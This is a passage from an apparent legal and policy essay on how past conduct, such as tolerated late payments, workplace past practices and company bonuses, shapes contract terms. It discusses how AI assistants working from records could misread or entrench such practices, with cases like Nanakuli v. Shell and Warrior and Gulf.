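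The smaller group has the stronger claim. The other 340 are disappointed, but most have lost nothing else if the employer corrects the error quickly. To do that, it needs to know who received the answer. If it kept no record, or waited until December to tell anyone, more people would rely on the mistake and the employer would have a weaker case for refusing them. Some of the 340 may also have a claim for reasons the example leaves out, such as having turned down another job partly because of the leave.

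A recruiting page can raise a similar problem before employment begins. If it makes a definite promise, such as "25 days' leave from your first day", a candidate might accept the job because of it. If the leave policy makes new employees earn those days month by month, an assistant that quotes only the policy would hide a conflict that the employer created. Schwarcz explains that, under the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, consumers' reasonable expectations similarly carry the most weight against a clear standard term when the business's own earlier promises shaped them.

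A manager's assurance is closer to what Darner heard from the insurance agent. If managers normally approve leave, an employee can reasonably believe a manager who writes, "Your break will count." She has a weaker case if she knew that only HR could decide. Either way, the assistant should treat the message as a possible promise made only to her.

The assistant should treat its own old answers the same way. If the employer adds chat transcripts to the documents it searches, the March answer could become a source for its answer to the next employee. One error could then spread through the workforce and begin to look like an established interpretation.

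### Who should honour the expectation

An assistant that automatically honoured all its past answers could commit the employer to large costs before anyone there had seen those answers. Automatically applying the corrected policy would leave employees who had trusted the earlier answer to bear the whole loss. The employer could instead let the assistant honour commitments up to a set limit and have someone with authority decide about anything expensive or recurring, such as a pension entitlement or a permanent change in working hours. The assistant might leave an already booked day off in place, for example, since this costs little and cancelling it could hurt the employee more than it would save the company. In every case, the assistant should tell the employee that its answers conflict and that she may have a claim.

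Some expectations should end as soon as the assistant corrects its answer. If an assistant wrongly told a factory worker that he could clear a jam with the power on, it must withdraw that answer immediately, even if he has relied on it for months. An employer may also be unable to honour a wrong answer about insured health benefits, because the insurer pays the claims and never made the promise. The employer could compensate the employee itself, but the assistant should not tell her that the insurer will pay.

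Employers may try to avoid these problems by printing "AI can make mistakes; the policy prevails" under every answer. A court might give that disclaimer some weight, particularly if the employee could easily have checked with HR. It is less convincing when the employer has removed other ways to check, and she cannot tell from it which answers to doubt. A specific warning, such as "I could not find a definition of service, so ask HR to confirm before you book," would be fairer and would probably protect the employer better.

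## Course of dealing and course of performance in vendor terms

Companies that regularly trade with each other form their expectations mostly from what the other side does, while an employee may form hers from what an assistant tells her. If a vendor requires payment within 30 days but has accepted it on day 45 for a year, the customer's finance department will probably start planning to pay on day 45.

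In American law, the main rules on this kind of evidence are in section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business transactions that every state has enacted at least in part. The New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), sets conditions for the three kinds of conduct that the Restatement ranks:

- For course of performance, the contract in dispute must give one party repeated occasions to perform. The other party must know how it is performing, have a chance to object, and accept the performance or let it pass.
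- For course of dealing, the parties' conduct in their earlier transactions must fairly count as their common understanding.
- For usage of trade, people in a place, occupation or trade must follow the practice so regularly that a party may expect it in this transaction too.

A court must first try to read the conduct and the express terms as consistent. If no reasonable reading does that, the Code follows the same order of priority as the Restatement: express terms, course of performance, course of dealing, then usage of trade. Under the Code, a judge can consider evidence of the last three without first finding the contract ambiguous, as the plain meaning rule would require.

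The Code's sales rules cover goods, such as laptops. A contract for consulting or online software may fall outside them, in which case a court could turn to the Restatement.

### Explaining a term or giving it up

Suppose a vendor's terms require payment "within 30 days", with no starting date, and the goods usually arrive 15 days after the invoice. A customer who pays 45 days after the invoice is paying 30 days after delivery. If the vendor accepts this every time, its conduct helps to show what the term means. Both companies seem to count from delivery, which would mean the customer has never been late.

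If the terms require payment "within 30 days of the invoice date", the same conduct cannot help interpret them, because day 45 is late on any reading. The vendor may still have waived its right to prompt payment, meaning it knowingly gave up the right, or the two companies may have modified the contract by agreeing on a new deadline. Section 1-303 allows course of performance as evidence of either, subject to the Code's rules on modification in section 2-209.

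The difference between a waiver and a modification matters most for future orders. Under section 2-209, a party can usually withdraw a waiver by giving reasonable notice that it will insist on the original term from now on, but not if the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that the change would be unjust. A vendor can't withdraw a modification this way, because the new deadline has become part of the contract.

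### The price of asphalt in Hawaii

In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), the Ninth Circuit allowed conduct to qualify a price term that seemed clear. Nanakuli, the second-largest paving contractor in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a 1969 contract that set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery." In January 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton. The letter announcing the increase arrived three days after the new price took effect.

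Nanakuli had already agreed to do work that needed 7,200 tons, at prices based on $44. It could not pass the increase on because the government agencies that awarded the largest paving contracts did not allow it. Nanakuli asked Shell for price protection, which meant holding the old price for that work, and Shell refused.

Other suppliers on Oahu routinely gave pavers price protection, including the companies that sold crushed rock and Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier, although their written contracts did not mention it. Shell had also kept charging its old price for four months in 1970 and three months in 1971, after the only two earlier increases under the 1969 contract.

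A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. On appeal, Shell argued that its two earlier concessions were only waivers. The Code's official comments gave this argument some support, since a single occasion is not a course of performance and judges should often prefer waiver when conduct is ambiguous. But only two occasions for price protection had arisen, and Shell had given it both times. A Shell official who had negotiated the contract had written in 1970 that a colleague could perhaps "bargain" over how long to hold the price. The judges thought this suggested that the official believed Nanakuli was entitled to some protection.

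Shell's other main argument was that price protection contradicted the written price. The Ninth Circuit replied that the practice applied only after a price increase, and only to work the paver had already committed to at a fixed price. It was therefore an exception to the price term, whereas a custom of letting the buyer set the price would have canceled the term. The court restored the verdict.

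The judges decided only that a reasonable jury could find for Nanakuli. Judge Kennedy, who wrote separately, stressed that the custom was well established and that Shell had not contradicted the main evidence of it. The two companies were also unusually close. Nanakuli had painted its trucks "Shell white", and Shell's local representative visited its offices at least once a week. A customer whose only evidence is that one vendor tolerated late payment has a much weaker case.

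### Merchants who keep favours separate

Lisa Bernstein, a law professor, argues that courts often misunderstand this kind of conduct. Her evidence in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (Bernstein, 1996) comes from the National Grain and Feed Association, whose members must arbitrate their disputes with each other. The arbitrators work in the trade, so they should be better than judges at recognising its customs. Yet they do not let conduct or custom vary a written contract or the association's trade rules.

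She attributes this to traders following two sets of norms. While they want to keep doing business, they overlook small failures and adjust to each other's problems. Once the relationship is ending, they want an arbitrator to enforce the contract as written. A court that infers the contract's meaning from how they behaved while cooperating may impose terms that neither side meant to be enforceable.

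*The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (Bernstein 2007) illustrates the argument with a buyer who keeps spare stock and accepts slightly late deliveries from sellers who have taken proper care. The sellers may offer a better price because they know the buyer is reasonable. But the buyer wants to insist on the deadline if a seller begins to take advantage. The buyer could not easily write this policy into the contract, because it would be hard to prove to an arbitrator how much care a seller had taken. If accepting a late delivery weakened the deadline, the buyer would have a reason to complain every time, even when the delay did no harm.

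The cotton trade has similar habits. Bernstein (2001) reports in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* that most sales of American cotton to domestic merchants and mills are subject to private arbitration. Mills that answered her survey said they first tried to settle problems between themselves. A significant share of the disputes that reached one cotton tribunal were between companies that did not intend to deal with each other again.

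This evidence shows that some experienced traders prefer written terms in a dispute, but not that most businesses do. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code reply that she has at most identified conditions in which its approach works badly. In *Should the law ignore commercial norms?*, Johnston (2001) takes seriously her claim that the law may destroy the norms it tries to enforce, and analyses which markets the claim is likely to fit.

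A vendor usually writes its payment terms alone, whereas the grain association's members vote on any change to their rules. Each firm has one vote, and small firms greatly outnumber large ones. A customer whose vendor has ignored its own form for years therefore has a better argument for relying on that conduct than a grain trader would. The 2007 report is also an admiring account of the association's system, and the association hosts it.

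Bernstein (2015), in *Custom in the Courts*, studied trade usage cases from 1970 to 2007 and found the factual assumptions behind the usual defence of the Code highly questionable. The Code's defenders generally argue that using custom saves businesses the cost of writing everything down without causing too many mistakes in court.

### Clauses against waiver and unwritten changes

Vendors often try to keep their leniency from counting against them. A no-waiver clause provides that a party does not lose a right by failing to enforce it. A related clause allows changes to the contract only in a signed document. Such a requirement is generally enforceable under Section 2-209, but an attempted change that fails to meet it can still operate as a waiver.

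Courts disagree about whether a waiver also requires reliance. In *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters* (1986), a buyer accepted late deliveries under a contract that could be changed only in a signed writing, then ended the contract. Writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, Judge Posner held that the seller could claim a waiver only if it had relied on the buyer's leniency. Judge Easterbrook dissented because he found no such requirement in the Uniform Commercial Code.

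No-waiver clauses have also had mixed results in cases about late payment. In *Shields v. Bradberry* (2017), a landlord had repeatedly accepted late rent under a lease that said doing so was not a waiver. The Texas Supreme Court held that a party can waive even a no-waiver clause, but not merely by doing what the clause says is not a waiver. By contrast, in *Moe v. John Deere* (1994), South Dakota's highest court held that a finance company that had repeatedly accepted late instalments on a tractor had to warn the farmer before repossessing it, despite a no-waiver clause.

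English law enforces requirements for signed changes more strictly. In *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), a company behind on its office fees said it had agreed a new payment schedule by telephone. The UK Supreme Court held that the agreement had no effect because the contract required signed changes. The court left room for an exception when one side has led the other to rely on an informal change, but the informal promise alone is not enough.

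A no-waiver clause does not always exclude conduct as evidence of meaning. A clause in Shell's printed form limited the use of past dealings and waivers against some of its rights. The trial judge relied on it to exclude evidence of earlier dealings, but the Ninth Circuit thought the clause too narrow to rule out every use of them. Under the Code's comments, judges assume that the parties took their past dealings for granted unless the contract "carefully negated" them.

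### The thirteenth order

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent is scheduling payment for the thirteenth order of laptops from one vendor. The terms require payment within 30 days of the invoice date and allow a late fee of 1.5% a month. The company paid two of the first twelve invoices on time and ten around day 45. The vendor accepted all ten late payments without charging a fee.

| Concept | When it applies | What the agent may infer |
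|---|---|---|
| Course of performance | All the orders fall under one continuing contract | The conduct could explain an unclear deadline, but this deadline is clear, so day 30 stands |
| Course of dealing | Each order is a separate contract | The same, with less weight if the parties' conduct under the current contract differs |
| Usage of trade | Other vendors regularly allow 45 days | Nothing, because twelve orders from one vendor are not evidence of what other vendors do |
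| Waiver | The vendor knowingly let the late payments pass | The vendor may have to give notice before it charges a fee or insists on day 30 |
| Modification | Both companies agreed to 45 days | Probably nothing, because silence is weak evidence that the vendor agreed to a permanent change |

The extra 15 days would apply to nearly every order and leave little of the 30-day term, whereas the price protection in Nanakuli's case applied only in particular circumstances. This difference weakens the argument the company could make from Nanakuli's victory, that the extra days are only an exception to the deadline.

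A no-waiver clause mainly affects the case in the fourth row of the table. In Texas, the vendor could probably charge the fee on the thirteenth order without warning. A court that followed South Dakota's approach might require notice first. If the terms had not specified when the 30 days began, the clause would matter less, because the company would be using the earlier payments to show what the deadline was rather than to claim that the vendor had given up a right.

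A simple calculation shows how an agent could go wrong. If the invoice is for $40,000 and the company borrows at 6% a year, paying 15 days late saves:

$40,000 × 0.06 × 15/365 ≈ $99

The late fee for half a month would be $300. An agent that looked only at these sums would pay late whenever it put the chance of a fee below 33%, and after ten late payments without a fee, its estimate would be far lower. The estimate might well be accurate, but it only predicts what the vendor will tolerate and does not show that the company has a right to the extra days. If the agent recorded 45 days as "the payment term", it would mistake the vendor's tolerance for a right, and finance staff might later repeat the mistake to the vendor.

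The agent should therefore schedule payment for day 30 unless the vendor has agreed to something else. It should ask a person in purchasing when the terms are unclear about the starting date, when the company needs the extra time, or when paying late could cost more than the fee, for instance if the vendor could suspend deliveries. If purchasing decides to approach the vendor, it should ask a narrow question, such as "Can we pay this invoice on day 45?" As the grain buyer's example suggests, a vendor may allow one extension but refuse to promise the same for every future order.

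### What the records leave out

The agent tests described earlier, by Panavas, Borkakoty, Cao and their colleagues, measured how models apply written policies but did not test whether a model can infer a contract term from a history of transactions. The difficulties below follow from the law and from what business records usually contain, so it is unknown how often agents would encounter them.

A payment record shows dates and amounts but rarely reasons. The vendor may have accepted payment on day 45 because it counted the payment period from delivery, because it valued the customer, or because nobody had switched on late fees in its billing software. In the last case, the vendor probably did not meet the Code's requirement of knowing about the late payments and accepting them without objection. Its records contained the dates, but perhaps no one looked at them.

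Shell's managers had a similar problem in 1974. The people who had negotiated the 1969 contract had left, and their three replacements had never seen it before Nanakuli came to discuss the increase. One told another to search the files for evidence of earlier price protection, but he found nothing from before 1972 because Shell had reorganised its departments that year. Neither asked Shell's representative in Hawaii, who had dealt with Nanakuli over both earlier increases. An agent that can search only the purchasing database could make the same mistake. It should ask the employee who manages the vendor relationship before concluding that no understanding exists.

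Emails may supply a reason, but business politeness makes them hard to interpret. Shell argued that Nanakuli had only "requested" price protection, so it could not have thought it had a right to it. The judges answered that long-term partners tend to ask politely even for what they are owed. A language model could make Shell's mistake with an email that begins "Would you mind holding the price?" It could also make the opposite mistake and treat a vendor's "No problem, pay when you can" as a new contract term.

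A vendor may replace its online terms between orders, so the agent needs to know which version applied to each order. If the company placed its first eight orders under one version and the next four under another, late payments under the old version may be only a course of dealing for the new one. If the new version added "we will charge late fees from March 1", the vendor's earlier leniency would be little help to the company. The Ninth Circuit quoted a scholar's view that a past practice becomes irrelevant when the parties adopt new language to abandon it.

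A new notice does not always end an old practice. In 1970, Shell wrote to its Hawaiian customers that it would stop guaranteeing prices for particular projects. The judges held that if price protection was part of the 1969 contract, Shell could not remove it by letter. The agent should therefore check whether the orders fall under a continuing contract and whether the vendor reserved the right to change it. The agent can check both if the terms for each order have been saved.

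The risk grows when both companies use agents. Suppose the customer's agent treats day 45 as normal and pays the next invoice on day 48. The vendor's agent accepts this because it is close to the previous dates. If payment slips another three days with each order, the customer will be paying on day 78 after ten more orders. Each agent could point to a consistent history, although nobody at either company decided to allow 78 days.

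The vendor's agent could accept an occasional late payment and state that this is a courtesy for that invoice only. This would be better than charging every late fee immediately, because the companies would keep the flexibility that made small favours useful. They could also agree that neither agent's silence changes a term and that only named employees can approve a new deadline. Those employees would still need to review the payments from time to time, because if the vendor's agent sent the same courtesy message for three years while accepting every late payment, a court might reasonably doubt that the vendor still meant it.

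### Which side gains

Conduct evidence helps the party that received more than the written terms gave it, such as a customer whose vendor accepted late payment or a vendor whose customer accepted late deliveries. Vendors usually write the terms in their own favour, so customers probably have more to gain from conduct evidence overall, and vendors more from a no-waiver clause. The party that relies on a past practice has to prove it, so good records also help.

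An employer that uses an agent to check vendors' invoices should expect this rule to help it in some disputes and hurt it in others. It may want a vendor's leniency to count when it pays late, but not want its own leniency to count when the vendor delivers late. An agent that searches the history only for the vendor's concessions will give its employer too optimistic a view of both disputes.

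## Past practice in labor arbitration

In a unionised workplace, an unwritten habit can become an obligation. Arbitrators use the term past practice for a consistent way of doing things that management and workers have both accepted. Like late payments that a vendor tolerates, a past practice is evidence of what the two sides agreed to. But an employer and a union can rarely switch to another partner, and arbitrators have treated a workplace's habits as something close to its law.

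These disputes usually begin with a grievance, a complaint that the employer has broken the collective agreement. The union and progressively more senior managers try to settle it. If they can't, an arbitrator both sides have accepted makes a final decision.

### The common law of the shop

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960). The company moved steel by barge and repaired its barges at a terminal in Alabama. Between 1956 and 1958 it cut the unionised workforce there from 42 to 23, partly because it had contracted maintenance work to outside firms. Those firms hired some of the laid-off workers at lower wages and assigned some of them to work on Warrior and Gulf's barges. The union filed a grievance, but the company refused to arbitrate because the agreement excluded matters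 that were "strictly a function of management".

Two lower courts agreed with the company, but the Supreme Court reversed and left the dispute to an arbitrator. Justice Douglas wrote that negotiators cannot foresee every problem in a workplace, so they may leave gaps for the practices of the industry and the shop to fill. He called those practices "equally a part of the collective bargaining agreement although not expressed in it".

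The Court did not decide whether the company had to keep using its own repair crews. In a 1985 case about newspaper printers, a federal appeals court rejected a union's argument that Douglas had made every established practice as binding as a written clause.

### When a habit counts

The usual test comes from *Celanese Corp. of America*, a 1954 arbitration award. The judges adopted it for Ohio in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Assn. of Cleveland Firefighters v. Cleveland* (2003). Under this test, a practice binds an employer and a union only if it meets three conditions:

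1. It is unequivocal.
2. It is "clearly enunciated".
3. Both sides have accepted it as settled and kept to it for a reasonable period.

In *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, Mittenthal (1961) told arbitrators to identify a past practice by its clarity and consistency, longevity and repetition, and acceptability. He thought no formula could fix the number of years or occasions required. Workers and supervisors must both know about the conduct and regard it as the correct way to handle the situation. Long silence from people who know about it can show acceptance, while constant complaints are evidence against acceptance. A practice extends only to the circumstances that produced it, so a way of assigning work on the night shift does not automatically apply during the day.

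The Ohio case depended on whether the firefighters' union had accepted the city's practice of moving shifts. Cleveland's firefighters worked 24-hour shifts, each followed by 48 hours off. Since the 1960s the city had moved individual shifts to balance staffing, which could leave a firefighter with 24 hours off before a shift and 72 after it. The city and the union signed their first agreement in 1977. The union tried to negotiate a ban on these moves in 1992, 1995 and 1998, and filed a grievance in 1999. The arbitrator ruled for the city because it had moved shifts openly for more than 30 years. The court's majority held that the union's efforts in bargaining showed it had never accepted the practice, and that the practice violated the agreement's clause on hours.

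Judge Grendell, dissenting in part, replied that the union had raised no objection for 15 years after the first agreement. That is a strong point about those years, but the case should worry anyone who builds software to find practices in records. The objections were in bargaining proposals, so a scheduling log would have contained three decades of shift changes and no grievances.

### Four uses of past practice

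The least controversial use of past practice is to explain an unclear clause. Mittenthal's example is an agreement that gives premium pay for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and, at his supervisor's request, from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, he worked eight hours each day and earns no premium. If it means the 24 hours after his usual starting time, his first two hours on Tuesday count toward Monday, so he worked ten hours that day and earns the premium for two of them. An arbitrator would look at how the employer had paid for early starts in the past.

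A federal court considered an arbitration award based on past practice in *CP Equipment Co. v. Intern. Ass'n of Machinists* (1976). The agreement gave laid-off employees "bumping" rights, which let them take the job of someone with less seniority, but did not specify when they had to use them. Employees had been able to wait until the company announced that they would have to bump at the time of the layoff. The arbitrator relied on past conduct to decide what the parties had intended, and noted that neither side had tried to change the practice in negotiations.

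Past practice can also clarify a general standard, such as the requirement of just cause for discipline. If managers have always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes and then suddenly punish a worker for it, the worker can argue that they lacked just cause.

Finding an obligation that the agreement never mentions is more controversial. Arbitrators have stopped employers from unilaterally ending paid lunch periods, maternity leave, free milk and cheap home electricity. They usually reason that the negotiators knew about the benefit and assumed it would continue unless someone objected. Harry Shulman, the permanent arbitrator for Ford and its union, doubted that employers and unions generally share this assumption. He guessed that many would never reach an agreement if either side insisted on a clause that either preserved all existing practices or let the employer change them freely.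 He therefore wanted some evidence of a common understanding. Requiring this evidence is fairer to the employer, but it is hard for a union to find decades later.

In *Judsen Rubber Works, Inc. v. Manufacturing, Production & Service Workers Union* (1995), a federal district court in Illinois refused to enforce an award based on this kind of obligation. For at least 24 years, the company had let workers stop 10 or 15 minutes early to wash and had paid them a fixed amount of weekly overtime, whether they washed or not. It ended the payment in 1993. The arbitrator ordered the company to restore it, although the agreement listed when overtime was due and washing was not on the list.

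Courts normally enforce an arbitrator's reading of an agreement even when they think it is wrong. But Judge Castillo found that this arbitrator had not interpreted the agreement at all. The arbitrator had treated the practice as a clause and let it override the overtime article, although the agreement barred him from adding to its terms. The award might have survived if he had explained why the overtime article left room for the payment.

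The most disputed use of past practice is to change clear contract wording. The arbitrator Benjamin Aaron imagined an agreement under which seniority governed "in the following situations only: promotions, downgrading, layoffs, and transfers", but the employer had also assigned overtime by seniority for five years. Aaron would have required the employer to continue this practice if the negotiators had never considered overtime, perhaps because they had copied the clause from another agreement. Mittenthal found this persuasive in 1961, provided the practice was strong enough to show that both sides had agreed to change the text. Alex Elson, who commented on Mittenthal's paper, asked how a union official's inaction could amend an agreement that the members may have had to ratify.

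Mittenthal reported in *The Ever-Present Past* (1994) that most arbitrators would by then follow clear contract language, even if both sides had accepted a practice that contradicted it. Agreements had grown from 30 pages to 100, and some employers had negotiated clauses that abolished all unwritten practices. *Handling Past Practices Disputes*, a guide from MCO, a union of Michigan corrections officers, likewise describes rulings that favour practice over contrary language as "exceptions rather than the rule".

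*Past Practice*, a conference paper from the Montana Department of Labor and Industry, notes that people quote the 1994 reassessment much less often than the original. A language model that learned arbitration law from commentary might therefore be too likely to conclude that a practice overrides the text, so its answers on that point need checking.

### Benefits and work methods

If a factory has always moved materials by hand truck, the workers who push the trucks have an interest in keeping them, but an arbitrator would still be unlikely to stop the employer from installing a conveyor belt. An arbitrator would be much more likely to protect a paid lunch period that had existed for just as long.

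Shulman distinguished two kinds of practice in a 1952 award at Ford. Some practices rest on mutual agreement, and only mutual agreement can change them. Others are choices that managers made because they were convenient at the time, which he called "present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things". If these were also binding, a company and a union could spend months negotiating the details of an agreement and later learn that they had unknowingly committed themselves to something more important.

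Mittenthal preferred Shulman's test to a simple rule that protects benefits and leaves methods to management, because many practices are both. A five-person crew, for example, is a way of running a machine, but it also provides a fifth job. He conceded that arbitrators are much more likely to infer an agreement when the practice is a benefit. This seems sensible, since employees may count a paid break as part of their pay when they decide whether to accept a wage offer. In 1994 he supposed that arbitrators would find mutual agreement behind a long-standing paid lunch period but not behind an 8 a.m. starting time, and he expected them to disagree about a Thanksgiving turkey.

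### How a practice ends

An employer that wants to end an unwritten benefit usually has to wait for the next round of bargaining. It must tell the union that it will no longer consent to the practice. The union then loses the benefit unless it gets it written into the new agreement.

Neither side can end a past practice just by giving notice if the practice explains an unclear clause, because the clause keeps the meaning that practice gave it. To change that meaning, the two sides have to rewrite the clause or agree to read it differently. For example, if payroll had always counted career breaks as "service" under a collective agreement, and the union had accepted this, HR would have to negotiate a change rather than announce a new policy.

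A practice can also end early if the reason for it disappears. Mittenthal described crane operators who received extra rest because they handled very hot materials or because their work demanded unusual concentration. The employer then air-conditioned one cab and stopped that operator's extra rest. This was justified if the rest was for the heat, but not if it was for the concentration. The record of rest breaks fits both explanations, so resolving the dispute requires finding out why the practice began.

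Agreements in the American steel industry have a formal version of this rule. They preserve "local working conditions", but let management change one of these conditions if it has changed the basis for it. Management can justify a smaller crew if new equipment reduces the work. If it only discovers that four people could always have done the work of five, the basis has not changed, and it may have to keep the crew of five.

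### The third Christmas bonus

German employees can acquire similar rights without a union. Under the doctrine of *betriebliche Übung* (company practice), an employer's repeated conduct can add a term to its employees' contracts. The Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, treats the conduct as an offer that employees silently accept. The court considers how employees could reasonably have understood the conduct, whether or not the employer intended to commit itself.

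In *10 AZR 526/10* (2011), the Bundesarbeitsgericht repeated its rule that an annual bonus for the whole workforce normally becomes binding after three payments without reservation. An employer that paid a Christmas bonus in 2023, 2024 and 2025 could therefore owe one in 2026. A leaflet from the German trade union federation, DGB (2025), gives employees the same rule for bonuses of the same amount each year.

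The employer can prevent the bonus from becoming a contractual right by making a clear reservation when it pays. But the 2011 decision also held that a blanket clause in the employment contract declaring every future benefit voluntary is generally invalid. Once the right exists, the employer normally needs the employee's agreement to remove it.

The threshold of three payments does not apply in every case. In *10 AZR 19/04* (2004), an employee claimed a work anniversary payment, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht found that the employer had made too few such payments to bind itself. A payment made by mistake may not create a right either. In March 2010, the Bundesarbeitsgericht let an employer recover €205 of an annual bonus that it said it had overpaid in error. A payment to only one employee lacks the collective element that company practice requires, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2015) accepted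 that the employee may still have an individual claim.

The German rule would work badly as a general setting for an AI assistant, even though a program could easily count three unreserved bonuses. For most requests, a count is not enough. Three approvals to work from home, for example, might come from one manager in one week, and they would not give the whole workforce a reason to expect anything.

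### Learning a norm from tickets and approvals

Mittenthal ended his 1961 paper by doubting that an IBM computer could ever show an arbitrator's judgment. A computer may still help collect the evidence. Shulman complained that union witnesses and supervisors each remember the occasions that help their own side, which leaves the arbitrator in "a bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views". Written records would have helped, but they were expensive to organise and employers seldom kept them for long. An AI system can read thousands of old tickets in an afternoon.

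Some research has examined whether language models can infer rules from decisions. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Arduin Findeis and colleagues started with pairs of AI-written answers and a record of which answer people or models had preferred. A model proposed principles that might explain these choices, and the researchers kept the principles that best helped a model reproduce the choices. They tested the method on artificial data with known principles and on real human choices, and used it to look for biases in the feedback. But a principle that reproduces past choices need not be the reason for them, and several principles may fit equally well.

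What a model learned in training also affects how it reads examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, such as praise labelled as negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones could follow it. Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the labels' usual meanings. Those models are now old, and neither experiment used workplace records. Still, an HR assistant could similarly apply the usual rule about career breaks when this employer's records point to a different one.

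An assistant could apply the arbitrators' test in five steps:

1. **Describe the practice narrowly.** Include who received what, under which clause and in what circumstances.
2. **Count human decisions on the disputed point.** Merge repeat tickets, and leave out requests that would have had the same result on either reading.
3. **Look for the reason behind each exception.** Group exceptions by decision-maker as well as by circumstances.
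4. **Find evidence that both sides knew.** Check grievances, settlements, bargaining proposals and messages to union representatives.
5. **Check whether the practice can still apply.** A statute, a clause abolishing past practices or a change in conditions may rule it out.

The first step guards against a mistake a statistical system could easily make. Mittenthal imagined a plant with two crews of electricians, where overtime always went to the crew already on the job. Over the years, each crew happened to receive about the same amount. A model might infer that the practice was to share overtime equally, although nobody had tried to do that.

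The reasons for an exception matter because a fair rule can produce different results in different cases. In another of Mittenthal's examples, an employer had suspended several long-serving employees for fighting, then dismissed a recent hire who had no justification for starting a fight. The dismissal did not necessarily break the practice, since length of service and provocation could explain the earlier leniency.

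### Forty requests for an extra day

Suppose a collective agreement grants an extra day of leave after "seven years' service". An assistant finds 40 requests from employees who had taken career breaks. The log, which is invented, contains the following:

| Entries | Number | Result | Evidence of what "service" means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat tickets from employees already counted | 4 | Refused | No |
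| Employees who had worked seven years even without counting the break | 6 | Granted | No, because they qualified on either reading |
| Requests the assistant decided without human review | 5 | Refused | No |
| Requests decided by HR officers for four departments | 17 | Refused | Yes |
| Requests decided by the warehouse manager, where a letter granted the break "with continuity of service" | 6 | Granted | Yes |
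| Requests decided by the warehouse manager, with no such letter | 2 | Granted | Yes |

The whole log contains 26 refusals and 14 grants, so 65% of the entries are refusals. Among the 25 useful decisions, 68% are refusals. The HR officers refused every time and the warehouse manager granted every time, so neither percentage describes what any of them did.

The letters may explain most of the difference. A rule that career breaks count only when a letter preserves continuity fits 23 of the 25 decisions. But every employee with a letter worked in the warehouse, so we can't tell from the log whether the decisions followed this rule or one manager was generous. He approved two requests without a letter, which suggests generosity. The assistant should ask him why he approved them, and ask HR whether it has ever decided a case where the employee had a letter.

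His decisions would not bind the whole company in any case. Mittenthal wrote in 1994 that officials in one department cannot create a plant-wide practice, which requires that plant-wide representatives knew or should have known about it. In a case before the FLRA, which oversees labour relations in the US federal government, an arbitrator had rejected a practice because the local supervisor lacked authority to bind the agency and the union. The union argued that the agency had known about the practice and let it continue. An assistant should therefore look for signs that senior HR staff knew about the warehouse grants. A payroll clerk who entered the extra days may not have known they were exceptions.

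HR's 17 refusals are better evidence of a company-wide reading, but the union may not have known about them. Each employee knew about one refusal, and perhaps none told a union representative. MCO's *Checklist for Past Practice* asks whether the parties have negotiated a contract since the practice began without repudiating or limiting it. If the union had proposed in the last negotiations that career breaks count, an arbitrator who followed the Ohio majority might find that the union never accepted HR's reading.

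HR could answer that it is using the refusals only to explain an unclear word. Mittenthal thought that a practice was often enough for that purpose, without separate proof of mutual agreement. So the refusals have some value as evidence even if the union's position is unknown. A fair report would state that HR refused all 17 recorded requests outside the warehouse, that the warehouse manager granted all eight he received, and that the records do not show whether the union accepted either approach.

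The log also omits employees who never made a request. Some may have assumed that HR would refuse. Others may have received the day automatically, in which case the payroll system could contain dozens of grants that have no ticket. The assistant should compare the log with leave balances before it reports a practice of refusal.

### Patterns that should not become norms

Discrimination can look like a clear past practice. Suppose managers approved flexible hours for 18 of 20 mothers and 3 of 20 fathers over five years. A model trained to predict approvals would learn to favour mothers, and more consistent discrimination would make the norm appear clearer. Neither a practice nor a collective agreement can authorise unlawful discrimination, so the assistant should report the pattern to someone who can investigate it. Deleting the field for sex would not be enough, because a request that mentions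 paternity leave also reveals the employee's sex.

Tolerated misconduct causes a similar problem. If supervisors have approved taxi claims without receipts for years, those approvals may affect whether the employer can fairly punish someone for an old claim, but they do not by themselves give employees a right to submit more claims without receipts. The supervisors may also have had no authority to change the rule. An assistant that learned from their approvals would treat their lax enforcement as company policy.

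An assistant can also create the appearance of a practice by learning from its own decisions. In the log above, people refused 17 requests and granted eight. If the assistant copies the majority and refuses the next 75, the record will contain 92 refusals in 100 decisions. The practice will look far more consistent, although no person has reconsidered the question. A manager's approval adds little evidence of a practice if the manager saw the assistant's recommendation first and clicked "confirm". The log should record who decided each request and whether that person had seen a recommendation.

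Employees may still have relied on what the assistant did. Under the German approach, if an automated system paid everyone a Christmas bonus for three years without reservation, a court might well require the employer to keep paying it, even if no manager had noticed. The payments would be good evidence of what employees could expect, though not of what managers meant by an unclear policy.

An assistant might also preserve a practice that the employer is free to change. If managers have always approved overtime by email, and the company moves approvals to a new system, the assistant may have 3,000 examples of the old method and only one announcement of the new one. It should still follow the announcement, because the old method was a management choice. It should be more careful with an announcement ending paid lunch periods, because the employer might have to wait for the next union negotiations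 to make that change. The assistant therefore needs a record, for each practice it learns, of the apparent reason for the practice, the agreement in force at the time, and any notice or bargaining proposal that could end it.

American employers without a union usually have more freedom to change their future practices. Past approvals can still help show what a handbook means, but they are less likely to create a separate obligation. An AI assistant that applied union arbitration rules to such a workplace could overstate employees' legal rights.

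## Just cause and fair notice in AI-assisted discipline

The arbitrators who decide whether a workplace habit has become binding also decide whether an employer may punish a worker, usually under a standard called just cause. The employer must have a fair reason, establish the facts fairly, and choose a punishment proportionate to the offence. According to training slides from the Montana Department of Labor & Industry, the employer has the burden of proof.

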